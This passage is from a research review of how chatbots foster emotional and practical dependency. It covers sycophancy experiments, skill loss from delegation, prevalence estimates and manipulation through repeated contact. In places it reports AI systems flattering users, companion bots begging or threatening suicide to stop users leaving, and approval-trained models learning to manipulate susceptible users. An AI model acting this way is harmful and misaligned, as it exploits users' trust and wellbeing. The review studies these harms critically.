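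These percentages are less alarming than they sound. The sorting used only the direction of each change, so someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts as showing the dependency pattern. The pattern also appeared in about a fifth of the people who used a deliberately cold chatbot. Nobody had to show compulsive use, neglect of other people or any loss of autonomy to be counted, and the trial could hardly have detected compulsive use, because participants were paid to talk to the chatbot on a fixed schedule.

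Separation distress is also a weak measure. It was measured with a single question, and most of the rise came in the last week. People were parting from the chatbot for a weekend on the first three Fridays but permanently on the fourth, and one would expect some extra sadness at the end of any pleasant month. The differences between versions were also small. Even between the two most extreme settings, distress grew only about 1.2 points a week faster with the warm chatbot, on a 100-point scale.

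The researchers also tested behaviour, because people may not report their feelings accurately. At the end of the study, participants could leave or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Some 44% said goodbye. The odds were twice as high as after a single session, although participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies. Goodbyes were most common at the moderate setting, which fits the other results. But they were also fairly common with the coldest version, so the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not differ significantly. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

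It is also hard to say what caused the attachment because steering the model towards relationship-seeking made it more sycophantic. Its score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. Participants may therefore have grown attached because the chatbot acted as if it liked them, because it agreed with them, or both.

The trial is good evidence that a warm chatbot's appeal can fade while people's sadness at losing the chatbot grows. Interpreting this pattern as dependency relies mainly on an analogy with addiction.

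### When other people seem like harder work

A chatbot could also create dependency by changing how its user sees other people. Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her flatmate. Her brother needs the background explained, gets a detail wrong and suggests that she might apologise. The chatbot follows her account at once and takes her side. After a few weeks of such conversations, she may find ringing her brother a chore, even though he has not changed.

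Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, examined this possibility in five studies with 3,075 people. In the first study, 228 participants were asked what support they wanted with a personal problem. They wanted understanding and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI system (d = 0.77 and 0.64), but valued information about equally from both.

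In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version affirmed their views, and the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking a side. People rated the sycophantic version higher for understanding (d = 0.54) and reassurance (d = 0.73), but no higher for information. The sycophantic version therefore provided the kinds of support that people said they wanted from friends and family.

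After one conversation with the sycophantic version, participants in a third study (592 people) thought it would take more effort to make a chosen friend, relative or partner understand the same problem (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.26). In this way, talking to a chatbot might replace talking to a friend without anyone intending it.

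#### Three weeks of advice

The fourth study followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants either had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or were in a control group that used no chatbot. The conversations were about situations where agreement could do harm, such as wanting to end a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People generally preferred to take personal problems to close friends and family rather than to the chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (d = 0.19). The sycophantic group only slightly preferred the people closest to them over the chatbot. They were also less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20), though the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

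The researchers think this comparison explains the lower satisfaction. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction, but the researchers did not vary the gap separately, so something else could have caused both changes. For example, the chatbot might have turned people against their friends by taking the user's side in quarrels. An additional experiment with 1,099 people found no sign that a single conversation with the sycophantic version made them blame the other person more.

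These results support only the first part of the substitution account. People's preferences and feelings shifted slightly, but they did not withdraw from anyone. The change in where they would go for advice appeared early and then persisted, so the study does not show that it keeps growing with use. The main comparison was also with a neutral chatbot, so it measures the effect of flattery more than that of using a chatbot.

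The effects were not concentrated among people with few social ties or among those who already trusted AI advice. A person with plenty of friends may be as likely as a lonely one to start finding their friendships less satisfying, though a smaller loss would matter to the lonely person.

### How one good conversation affects the next choice

Many people who confide in a chatbot did not set out to. For example, a worker asks for help with a tense email to a colleague and mentions that she has been dreading Monday. The chatbot's reply is kind, and she feels better than she expected to. The next time she is upset, she goes to it first. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that this is a common route to emotional support from AI. They cite an analysis of a Reddit community for AI companionship, which suggests that many members started with ordinary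 tasks.

Shi and colleagues call the process path-dependent, meaning that earlier choices and experiences influence later ones. It can begin in someone who is neither lonely nor looking for a companion. An unexpectedly good experience raises the person's opinion of the chatbot as a confidant, and each time they talk to it again instead of to a friend, the friend has no chance to do better.

The same researchers tested the effect of one conversation in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). In two experiments, people recalled a recent emotional event and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random, regardless of their preference, for a five-minute text conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5%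 of those who had talked to a person.

The difference is large for five minutes of conversation, and most of it came from people moving away from AI after talking to a person. Among that group, the share who preferred AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Among those who talked to an AI, it rose by only about 2 points, from about 68%. Many of those who talked to a stranger found them much less judgemental than they had feared. People who always take their troubles to a chatbot never get the chance to find this out.

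One conversation is also unlikely to set anyone's course. Suppose that people always get the partner they choose, and that only their latest conversation affects the next choice. Talking to an AI instead of a person then makes them 24.6 percentage points more likely to choose an AI next time. The effect on later choices shrinks by the same proportion each time:

effect on the nth choice = 0.246ⁿ

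It is about 6 points on the second choice and 1.5 points on the third. A lasting habit can form only if the effects of repeated conversations add up in a way this simple model leaves out.

Repeated use seems to make people more willing to take personal matters to an AI. In a 28-day trial that OpenAI ran with MIT, the share willing to do so rose from 32% to 43% among people told to discuss personal topics with ChatGPT each day, and from 25% to 34% among those free to discuss anything. It hardly changed among those given impersonal topics. The result for free conversation is more relevant to everyday use, because only about a tenth of those conversations were for emotional support. However, these figures are all stated preferences, and people who say they would talk to an AI may still turn to another person.

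### How delegation weakens a skill

People can come to depend on a chatbot for practical tasks without feeling any affection for it. Someone who asks it to do a task gets less practice and finds the task harder when they next try it alone, which makes asking again more attractive. An experienced translator may lose a skill this way, and a trainee may never learn it. Most experiments so far have tested whether chatbot use keeps people from learning a skill.

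*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. In each, one group worked on problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while a control group did the same problems without AI. For the fraction problems, the researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, so the researchers could measure how readily they gave up.

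| Experiment | Solved alone: after AI | Solved alone: control | Skipped: after AI | Skipped: control | Effect on solving (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | −0.45 |
| 2: fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | −0.20 |
| 3: reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | −0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could meet that threshold by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, they screened everyone before giving anyone access to the AI. The gap fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

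How people used the assistant seems to matter a great deal. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The groups had performed similarly on the screening test. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start.

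Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up sooner. Quick answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that normal effort starts to feel excessive. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out what they can do alone. Both effects could reinforce themselves over months of use. But the sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards. Participants also earned nothing for correct answers, and some may have given up because they were annoyed to lose the assistant.

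#### Evidence from schools and workplaces

A larger experiment in real classrooms found the same pattern among nearly 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics, some of whom had unrestricted access to a tutor based on GPT-4. According to *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of this research, access raised their practice grades by 48%, but in a later exam without the tutor they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version of the tutor that guided students instead of answering for them largely avoided this harm.

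The same can happen to professionals learning something new. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, and let a random half use AI. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged about 50% and the others 67% (d = 0.74). According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), AI did not save the AI group a significant amount of time, and those who delegated the work to it scored lowest.

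Other experiments have found the opposite. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people studied with or without an AI assistant. Access to the assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked it to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no harm when researchers removed an assistant, and some of the assistant's benefit carried over to the next exercise.

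These results conflict less than they seem to, because learning suffered mainly where the AI did the part of the work that would have taught the person something. For example, asking a chatbot for a proof usually isn't good practice, though asking it why a proof works can be.

There is much less evidence that people lose skills they already have. The best-known case involves a medical image-reading system, not a chatbot. After clinics introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies, experienced doctors working without it found at least one growth in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of performance did not clearly decline. The result is a reason to run better studies, but it is weak evidence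 that using ChatGPT for a year will make a good writer worse.

### Product features and commercial incentives

Companies can encourage dependency without aiming to. In the UK trial, warmth added most to a chatbot's appeal in the first session, so a developer who trains a model on ratings of short conversations will overestimate how much users will like its warmth a month later. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.3, not far below the 0.5 that produced the most attachment.

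People prefer flattering chatbots for a similar reason. In the last of the five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which. Afterwards, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality would not solve this problem, because most would pick the sycophantic one, which makes their friends seem less satisfying.

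Constant availability is probably the main reason one good conversation becomes a habit. A chatbot answers at any hour, even when friends are asleep, at work or dealing with their own troubles. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, adds that companion chatbots combine availability with validation and freedom from judgement, which people rarely get together from one another. Companies that measure success by time spent, messages sent or return visits have a reason to strengthen all these features. Some companion apps also discourage users from leaving, for example by making the chatbot appear to need their care, as people described in interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026).

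The effect of memory is less certain. Shi and colleagues expect it to speed up attachment, and want regulators to limit how much chatbots retain from emotional conversations. But in the UK trial, giving the chatbot a memory had little effect on how much users liked it or became attached to it. Users still found relationship-seeking versions without memory more personalised than the colder versions. Participants in the three-week sycophancy study also felt increasingly understood by a chatbot that had no memory of earlier conversations. A chatbot's warm manner may account for most of users' impression that it knows them.

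Reddit users who describe their own chatbot addiction often blame the control they have over the content. Shen and colleagues found complaints that users could customise chatbots to fit any fantasy and run many stories at once. These features matter most for people absorbed in role-play, who were the largest group in the study and may not be particularly attached to any one character.

Practical dependency forms mainly because a chatbot gives a complete answer for very little effort. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for more help when they had to give up less to get it, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. A chatbot that made people try first might teach them more, but it would also be slower. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* points out that firms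 which judge staff by speed will struggle to justify such a tool when a rival product gives the answer straight away.

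## How common is dependency among users of deployed chatbots?

Estimates of dependency range from 0.15% of users to 63% of conversations, mainly because researchers have counted different things. In a given week, probably fewer than 1% of a general-purpose assistant's users show a worrying emotional attachment to it, though that could still be well over a million people. This attachment is probably more common among users of companion chatbots, but the evidence comes from small groups of volunteers. Many more people call themselves dependent, including about a quarter of one group of young adults, but they mostly mean that they rely on a chatbot for work, study and decisions.

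### OpenAI's estimate

The lowest figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a total of 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If the rate has stayed the same, the number of people showing these signs is:

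0.0015 × 1.2 billion = 1.8 million a week

The rate dates from October 2025 and may have changed, because OpenAI has released new models since then. OpenAI also warns that later measurements may not be comparable, because it keeps refining its methods.

To produce the estimate, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide that distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning signs that someone is attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar distinction. Outside experts reviewed OpenAI's definitions, and an automated system searched real conversations for the signs.

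Even a very accurate system can badly miscount something this rare. OpenAI says that it has to accept some false alarms in order to find a useful share of the real cases. Suppose that 0.10% of users really are attached in this way, and that the system catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else:

share flagged = 0.80 × 0.10% + 0.07% × 99.9% ≈ 0.15%

Nearly half of the flagged users would be false alarms, even though the system classified more than 99.9% of all users correctly. The true rate could also be higher than the estimate, because the system can only detect what people write. A man who talks to ChatGPT about football until three every morning and keeps missing work may never write anything that sounds like attachment. OpenAI gives no error rate, and outsiders can't check the estimate without the company's data.

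The figure also covers only one week. Over a year, the share of regular users affected would be 0.15% if the same people showed the signs every week, and 7.8% if different people showed them each week. Neither extreme is likely. A weekly count therefore can't distinguish someone who relies heavily on ChatGPT for a fortnight after a divorce from someone who has done so for a year, although their situations are different.

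The share of messages suggests that even the flagged users mostly write about other things. About a fifth of their messages show attachment (0.03 / 0.15) if they each send as many messages as the average user, and 4% do if they send five times as many.

### Emotional use in ChatGPT's logs

OpenAI had already studied emotional use with researchers at MIT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations so that no person had to read them. They concentrated on people who used ChatGPT's voice mode, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. They counted anyone among the 1,000 heaviest voice mode users on a given day as a "power user", then looked closely at about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English.

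Even in this group, most people almost never showed most of the emotional signs, such as seeking support or expressing affection for the chatbot. The tenth of people who showed the signs most often did so regularly, and a few showed them in more than half of their conversations.

Phang and colleagues also tracked the power users for up to three months. Among those active on at least 14 days, emotional signs mostly stayed level or declined, but they became more frequent in a minority. This is evidence that heavy use does not generally lead to attachment. Dependency may have grown in that minority, but the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in these people's lives was responsible. The tracking would also have missed anyone who became attached before it began.

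A survey of 4,076 users had similar results. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend or found talking to it more comfortable than talking to someone face to face, and power users were only slightly more likely to do so than randomly chosen voice users. The survey appeared as an optional pop-up, so those who responded may not be typical.

### What chance decided in the 28-day trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fully describes the other half of the collaboration, a 28-day trial in which participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a businesslike voice or speak to a more expressive one. They also randomly assigned them personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and many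 of the best-known findings concern this choice.

| What differed between people | What decided it | Result after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Text or voice | Chance | At equal daily time, voice users were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent |
| Personal topics or free choice | Chance | At equal daily time, people given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent |
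| Minutes spent each day | The participant | People who spent longer were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable |
| Earlier use of companion chatbots | The participant | People with such experience were more dependent |

The link with time spent is the most consistent finding, and it appeared for both voice and text and for every kind of topic. The heaviest users also reported less contact with other people at the end of the study than at the start, and more dependence than after the first week. But a setback during the month, such as a break-up, could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which can't account for later events like these.

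Even the randomised comparisons need care, because people given the more expressive voice chose to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text). Fang and colleagues adjusted for this by comparing people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But someone who typed for six minutes a day was unusually keen for the text group, whereas six minutes was typical in the expressive-voice group. Comparing them partly undoes the random assignment, so the apparent advantage of voice may come from differences between the people being compared.

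Comparisons of voice and text also show that ordinary usage data can mislead. In a sample of ChatGPT conversations from late 2024, most signs of emotion were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, the text conversations contained more emotion. One likely reason for the difference is that people who already want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

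#### From correlation to headline

Some press coverage presented the correlations as causal. MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being in ChatGPT* lists seven headlines. Vice wrote that "People Who Use ChatGPT Too Much Are Becoming Emotionally Addicted to It", and Gizmodo wrote that lonely people were "Even Sadder After Using Chatbots". Engadget, New Atlas and Tom's Guide reported only correlations.

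The researchers were not always careful about causation either. Fang and colleagues put their results on time spent under the heading "Daily AI chatbot usage impacts loneliness and socialization with real people", which implies that usage is the cause. But OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint summary by the two teams, says that the findings on extended use are correlations and do not establish a cause.

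The trial can't show whether ChatGPT made people more or less lonely overall, because every participant used it. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. The trial also provides little evidence about severe dependency, because emotional dependence averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed.

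### Two weeks without AI

Taking chatbots away from people who already use them gives more direct evidence about everyday use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and software blocked more than 30 assistants. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

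Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. This is half the size of what is conventionally considered a small effect. A person picked at random from the 14-day group would be less lonely than a person picked at random from the one-day group about 53% of the time. The 14-day group also met more people in person (0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported (0.10). The difference in daily social contact grew over the 14 days. Their mood, general well-being and time spent working did not change significantly.

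In about 8% of the written answers from the 14-day group, participants said they had turned to friends, relatives or colleagues for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Others said they had more free time or felt more present in conversations. Overall, 41.5% of the answers described better social interactions, 42.3% described little or no change, and 8.8% described worse or mixed ones.

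The loneliness result needs to be replicated. If abstaining had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, which is only just under the usual 5% threshold. Participants also knew they were giving up AI and may have expected to become more sociable. The control group abstained for a day to reduce this problem, but two weeks of abstinence creates a stronger expectation than one day.

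#### What this says about dependency

The experiment shows that ordinary chatbot use can replace some contact with people. That is a social loss, but it isn't dependency. For example, a worker who asks ChatGPT about a spreadsheet formula instead of asking a colleague loses a short conversation, even if he could easily manage without either.

Two weeks without AI did not make participants feel worse on average, which is evidence against emotional dependency. The evidence on practical dependency is weaker. Participants spent about as long working as before, but working time doesn't show how much they got done or how well. Two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the one-day group, though there was no apparent difference when the abstinence ended.

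Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people most likely to be dependent probably didn't take part. The results suggest that most ordinary users can stop without distress, but they can't show how many users can't.

People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from abstaining. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so giving it up changes more of their day. The finding would fit a harm that builds up with use, but people chose when to sign up, and early adopters may differ from other users in other ways.

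The effect did not vary with how much time people spent with AI each day. This is surprising if long hours with a chatbot make people lonely, as the correlations in the 28-day trial might suggest. Both results would make sense if lonely people chose to talk for longer. But the two groups also used ChatGPT differently, and Zhao and colleagues relied on participants' own estimates of their time.

The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment ended, at 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 of the 625 people answered the follow-up survey. The 14-day group reported using AI less than the one-day group, but usage records from people who agreed to share them showed no significant difference. The difference in loneliness may have lasted because some participants had revived friendships that continued after the break.

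#### Short-term relief

Chatbots can also make people feel less lonely, even after short-term use, according to several earlier studies cited by Fang and colleagues. The British participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial felt a little better straight after talking to a warm version of the chatbot. These results are compatible with the finding that people became less lonely without AI, because the short-term studies measured immediate comfort, while the abstinence experiment measured the effect of removing a whole habit. A chatbot may comfort someone who would otherwise have had nobody to talk to, but months of asking it for help may leave the same person with fewer people to call.

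The balance probably differs between people. A chatbot may replace very little human contact for a housebound man with no family nearby. An office worker surrounded by colleagues has more of it to lose, even if each lost conversation is trivial.

### Users of companion chatbots

Nguyen and colleagues found at least one behaviour relevant to overreliance in 72 of 114 donated Character.AI and Replika conversations. This share, 63%, is the highest figure, but fewer than one in ten of the users' messages contained such a behaviour, and only 12 of the conversations contained an observable harm.

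Much of the gap between 63% and OpenAI's 0.15% comes from different thresholds. Nguyen and colleagues use a broad category that includes many contented users, while OpenAI looks for signs that attachment is crowding out the rest of someone's life. The 10.5% rate of observable harm is closer to what OpenAI measures, but it is a share of conversations, not people. Because it rests on only 12 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 18%.

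The donors were also an unusual group. Of the 303 adult users in an earlier survey, 167 agreed to share their chats. Nguyen and colleagues excluded people who sent only screenshots, as well as transcripts that were entirely role-play, which left 110 people. Users who were ashamed of their conversations, or had deleted the app in disgust, were probably less likely to take part, but people with an intense relationship to talk about may have been more willing to answer a survey on attachment. It is hard to say which bias is stronger.

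Leaving out role-play made sense because a character's declaration of love may not reflect the user's own feelings. But people absorbed in role-play were the largest group among the self-described addicts on Reddit, so leaving out these transcripts may exclude a common form of compulsive use.

Many of the donated records were also too short to show dependency developing. Among the 63 donors whose records had usable dates, half of the records covered less than about two and a half hours, although a few long ones raised the average to 92 days.

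### When a companion changes or closes

Nguyen and colleagues describe how users of the companion app Soulmate experienced its shutdown as the loss of a relationship. Some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

Users can also experience a change to a chatbot as a loss. *Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026) summarises an analysis of 137,154 posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. At least 30.5% of complaints about GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, involved emotional engagement with the chatbot. The researchers contrast this with an OpenAI estimate of 1.9%, and argue that how often people use ChatGPT emotionally is a poor measure of how much it affects them.

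The comparison isn't a fair one, because someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets and finds that the new model works just as well has no reason to post a complaint. A small group with strong feelings can therefore write a large share of the complaints. The 30.5% suggests that a rare kind of use can matter a great deal to the people involved, but it doesn't mean that nearly a third of users were attached.

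Grief alone is also weak evidence of dependency. People grieve for pets and for neighbours who move away, and this is not usually taken as a sign that the relationship was unhealthy. Anxiety and lost sleep are more worrying, especially if they last or if the person has nobody else to turn to. To estimate how common such reactions are, researchers would need to survey all of an app's users before and after it closes, because posts and interviews from upset users leave out those who moved to another app without distress.

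### Do the scales measure dependency?

Researchers usually measure dependency with questionnaires, but these may not capture what users mean by the word. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. When asked directly, 74 (26%) agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots. Yet on average, these 74 disagreed with the statements in existing dependence scales. Their typical answer was "strongly disagree" both to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" and to a statement about being unable to bear losing access.

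The 74 users' own accounts were mostly about practical tasks. They used chatbots often and for almost everything, wanted to save time, and handed over schoolwork and decisions they felt they should have managed themselves. One programmer thought their coding skills were weakening because they now spent more time reviewing code than writing it. Only five users turned to chatbots for reasons related to companionship, though some others relied on them to calm down or sort out their feelings.

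One explanation is that the scales miss practical dependency. They draw heavily on research into addiction and emotional dependence on other people, so their questions cover distress, absorption and need. A student who can no longer plan an essay alone may feel none of these while the chatbot is working. Fang and colleagues measured dependence with two of the scales that Milton and colleagues drew on, so the low scores in the 28-day trial don't show that participants could still work as well without ChatGPT.

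Another possible explanation is that the 39% of American language-model users who told pollsters they were growing overly dependent were using the word loosely, as people do when they say they are addicted to coffee. Both explanations could be partly right.

#### The case against calling it addiction

Sceptics have a stronger argument against the word "addiction". Milton and colleagues cite a warning that applying the symptoms of drug addiction to chatbot use can make ordinary behaviour look like an illness. Many people use a chatbot several times a day, become absorbed in it and like to have it available, as they might with a good novel or a mobile phone. Fang and colleagues cite research in which deeply involved video game players were doing better than lonely people who played more casually, so time spent playing was a poor guide to harm.

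To show that chatbots cause a distinct addiction, researchers would need evidence that people lose control of their use, that this loss of control harms them, and that it isn't mainly a symptom of another problem, such as depression. Large numbers of users and high scores on a scale don't establish any of this.

The sceptics make a good case against the diagnosis, but people may still be suffering. Some of the self-described addicts on Reddit had tried to cut down and failed. Someone who keeps losing sleep to a chatbot despite trying to stop has a problem, whether or not doctors agree on a name for it. Such accounts show that compulsive use exists, but not how common it is.

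### How many people, and which ones?

The most defensible estimate is that a few tenths of a percent of ChatGPT users show worrying emotional attachment in a given week, though the true share could be several times higher or lower. That means somewhere between several hundred thousand and several million people. Not all of them will stay attached for long, so fewer may have a lasting dependency. The rate is probably higher among users of companion chatbots, because many of them come for emotional support and the products encourage it, but the donated conversations can't show how much higher.

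Practical dependency may be far more common, but researchers have mostly measured how people feel about their own reliance. If the quarter of young weekly users who say they depend on chatbots are right, practical dependency is widespread. If most of them could still write an essay or plan a project without a chatbot after a few days of practice, it is much rarer. Researchers would need to test the same people with and without chatbots over several months to find out which is true.

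People who are already lonely or who treat the chatbot as a friend seem to be at greatest risk of emotional dependency. In the 28-day trial, participants who were lonelier at the start had more emotional conversations with ChatGPT. Participants who saw it as a friend, trusted it more or had used companion chatbots before were more dependent at the end. These are correlations, and some of the measures were taken only at the end, so dependence may have increased trust rather than the reverse.

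Frequent use may be a better warning sign of practical dependency than long sessions. Young adults who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while those who did not typically used them several times a week, but session length did not differ significantly between the two groups. A reminder to take a break after two hours would therefore miss someone who asks 30 quick questions a day.

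Smaller social harms appear to be much more common. The people who became less lonely when they went without AI had mostly used it for work and information, and few would have thought they had a relationship with a chatbot.

Teenagers may be especially vulnerable, but much of this evidence leaves them out. Both parts of the OpenAI and MIT research excluded people who said they were under 18, and the donated conversations came only from adults. Yet 12% of American teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to survey figures that Nguyen and colleagues cite. They also describe a lawsuit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III. His mother alleges that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from the rest of his life before he died by suicide.

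## Does repeated contact make people easier to manipulate?

Researchers have not shown that people become easier to manipulate the longer they use a chatbot, although they have shown that chatbots can persuade people and, in some settings, manipulate them. The idea is plausible, because people tend to feel closer to a chatbot and tell it more over time, but the experiments that come nearest to testing it have mostly found that repetition makes little difference.

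### Persuasiveness and susceptibility

Persuasiveness is easy to confuse with susceptibility. Persuasiveness is how far a message moves people compared with no message. Susceptibility here means how much further the same message moves someone because of their history with the sender.

Suppose a companion app tells users who are about to cancel that their companion will miss them. Among users in their first week, the message raises the share who stay from 10% to 20%. Among users who have had the app for a year, it raises the share from 50% to 60%. The long-standing users stay far more often, but the message added 10 percentage points in both groups, so they are no more susceptible to it. If it had raised their share to 75%, the difference would be:

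extra effect in long-standing users = (75 − 50) − (20 − 10) = 15 percentage points

Even this would not prove that the year of use was responsible, because people who keep an app for a year differ from those who delete it in a month. Researchers would need to randomly assign people to use the chatbot for a long or short time, and then randomly assign who receives the message.

Few studies come close to testing whether repeated contact makes people easier to manipulate. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most experiments use simplified, one-off scenarios, such as rating a single message. These can measure persuasiveness well, but not how it changes with repeated contact. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and between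 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which followed people for longer, more of the effect faded. AI shifted attitudes by 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation, but by only 1.9 points 5 to 10 months later. Neither result shows whether a tenth conversation would have been more persuasive than the first.

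A chatbot that tries to manipulate its user every evening may do more harm than one that tries once, even if the user never becomes more susceptible. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which covers nine experiments with 10,101 people, measures how often a chatbot uses manipulative cues separately from whether people change their beliefs or behaviour.

### Why a history might matter

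Rapport is the most obvious reason to expect repeated contact to make people easier to manipulate, since people who feel close to a chatbot may give it the benefit of the doubt, as they would a friend. In a five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, closeness rose in every group. Of ten plausible suggestions for using a paperclip, people whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions accepted on average about 0.5 more than people whose chatbot had no information about them. They accepted no more of the impossible suggestions, so they may have become more open to suggestions but not more gullible.

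A longer history also gives a chatbot more personal information that it could use to manipulate someone. If a woman mentions in March that she dreads growing old alone, a chatbot with a memory could use that fear in June to sell her a subscription. Nobody at the company would have to plan this, because simulations have shown that a model trained on users' approval can learn which users respond to manipulation.

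Flattery might make people less wary, and someone who feels that the chatbot understands them best may stop checking its claims with friends. In one experiment, using a sycophantic chatbot for three weeks slightly weakened people's preference for taking their problems to friends and family. The experiment did not test whether they also became easier to deceive.

Appeals to a user's fear of losing a relationship can only work if the user already feels attached. Such appeals could exploit the sadness at parting that Kirk and colleagues measured. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, researchers interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, and most also shared extracts from their chats. Some companions begged for the user's love, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Such a threat would probably mean little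 to a new user. But the study did not compare its participants with new users, and it recruited some of them because they had posted publicly about their experiences.

### A week with a human and an AI partner

Romance scams depend on building a relationship before exploiting it. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines scams in which criminals befriend or court someone by text for weeks or months, then steer them into a fraudulent investment. The researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations, many of them victims of trafficking, and ran an experiment to test whether a language model could build the same kind of trust.

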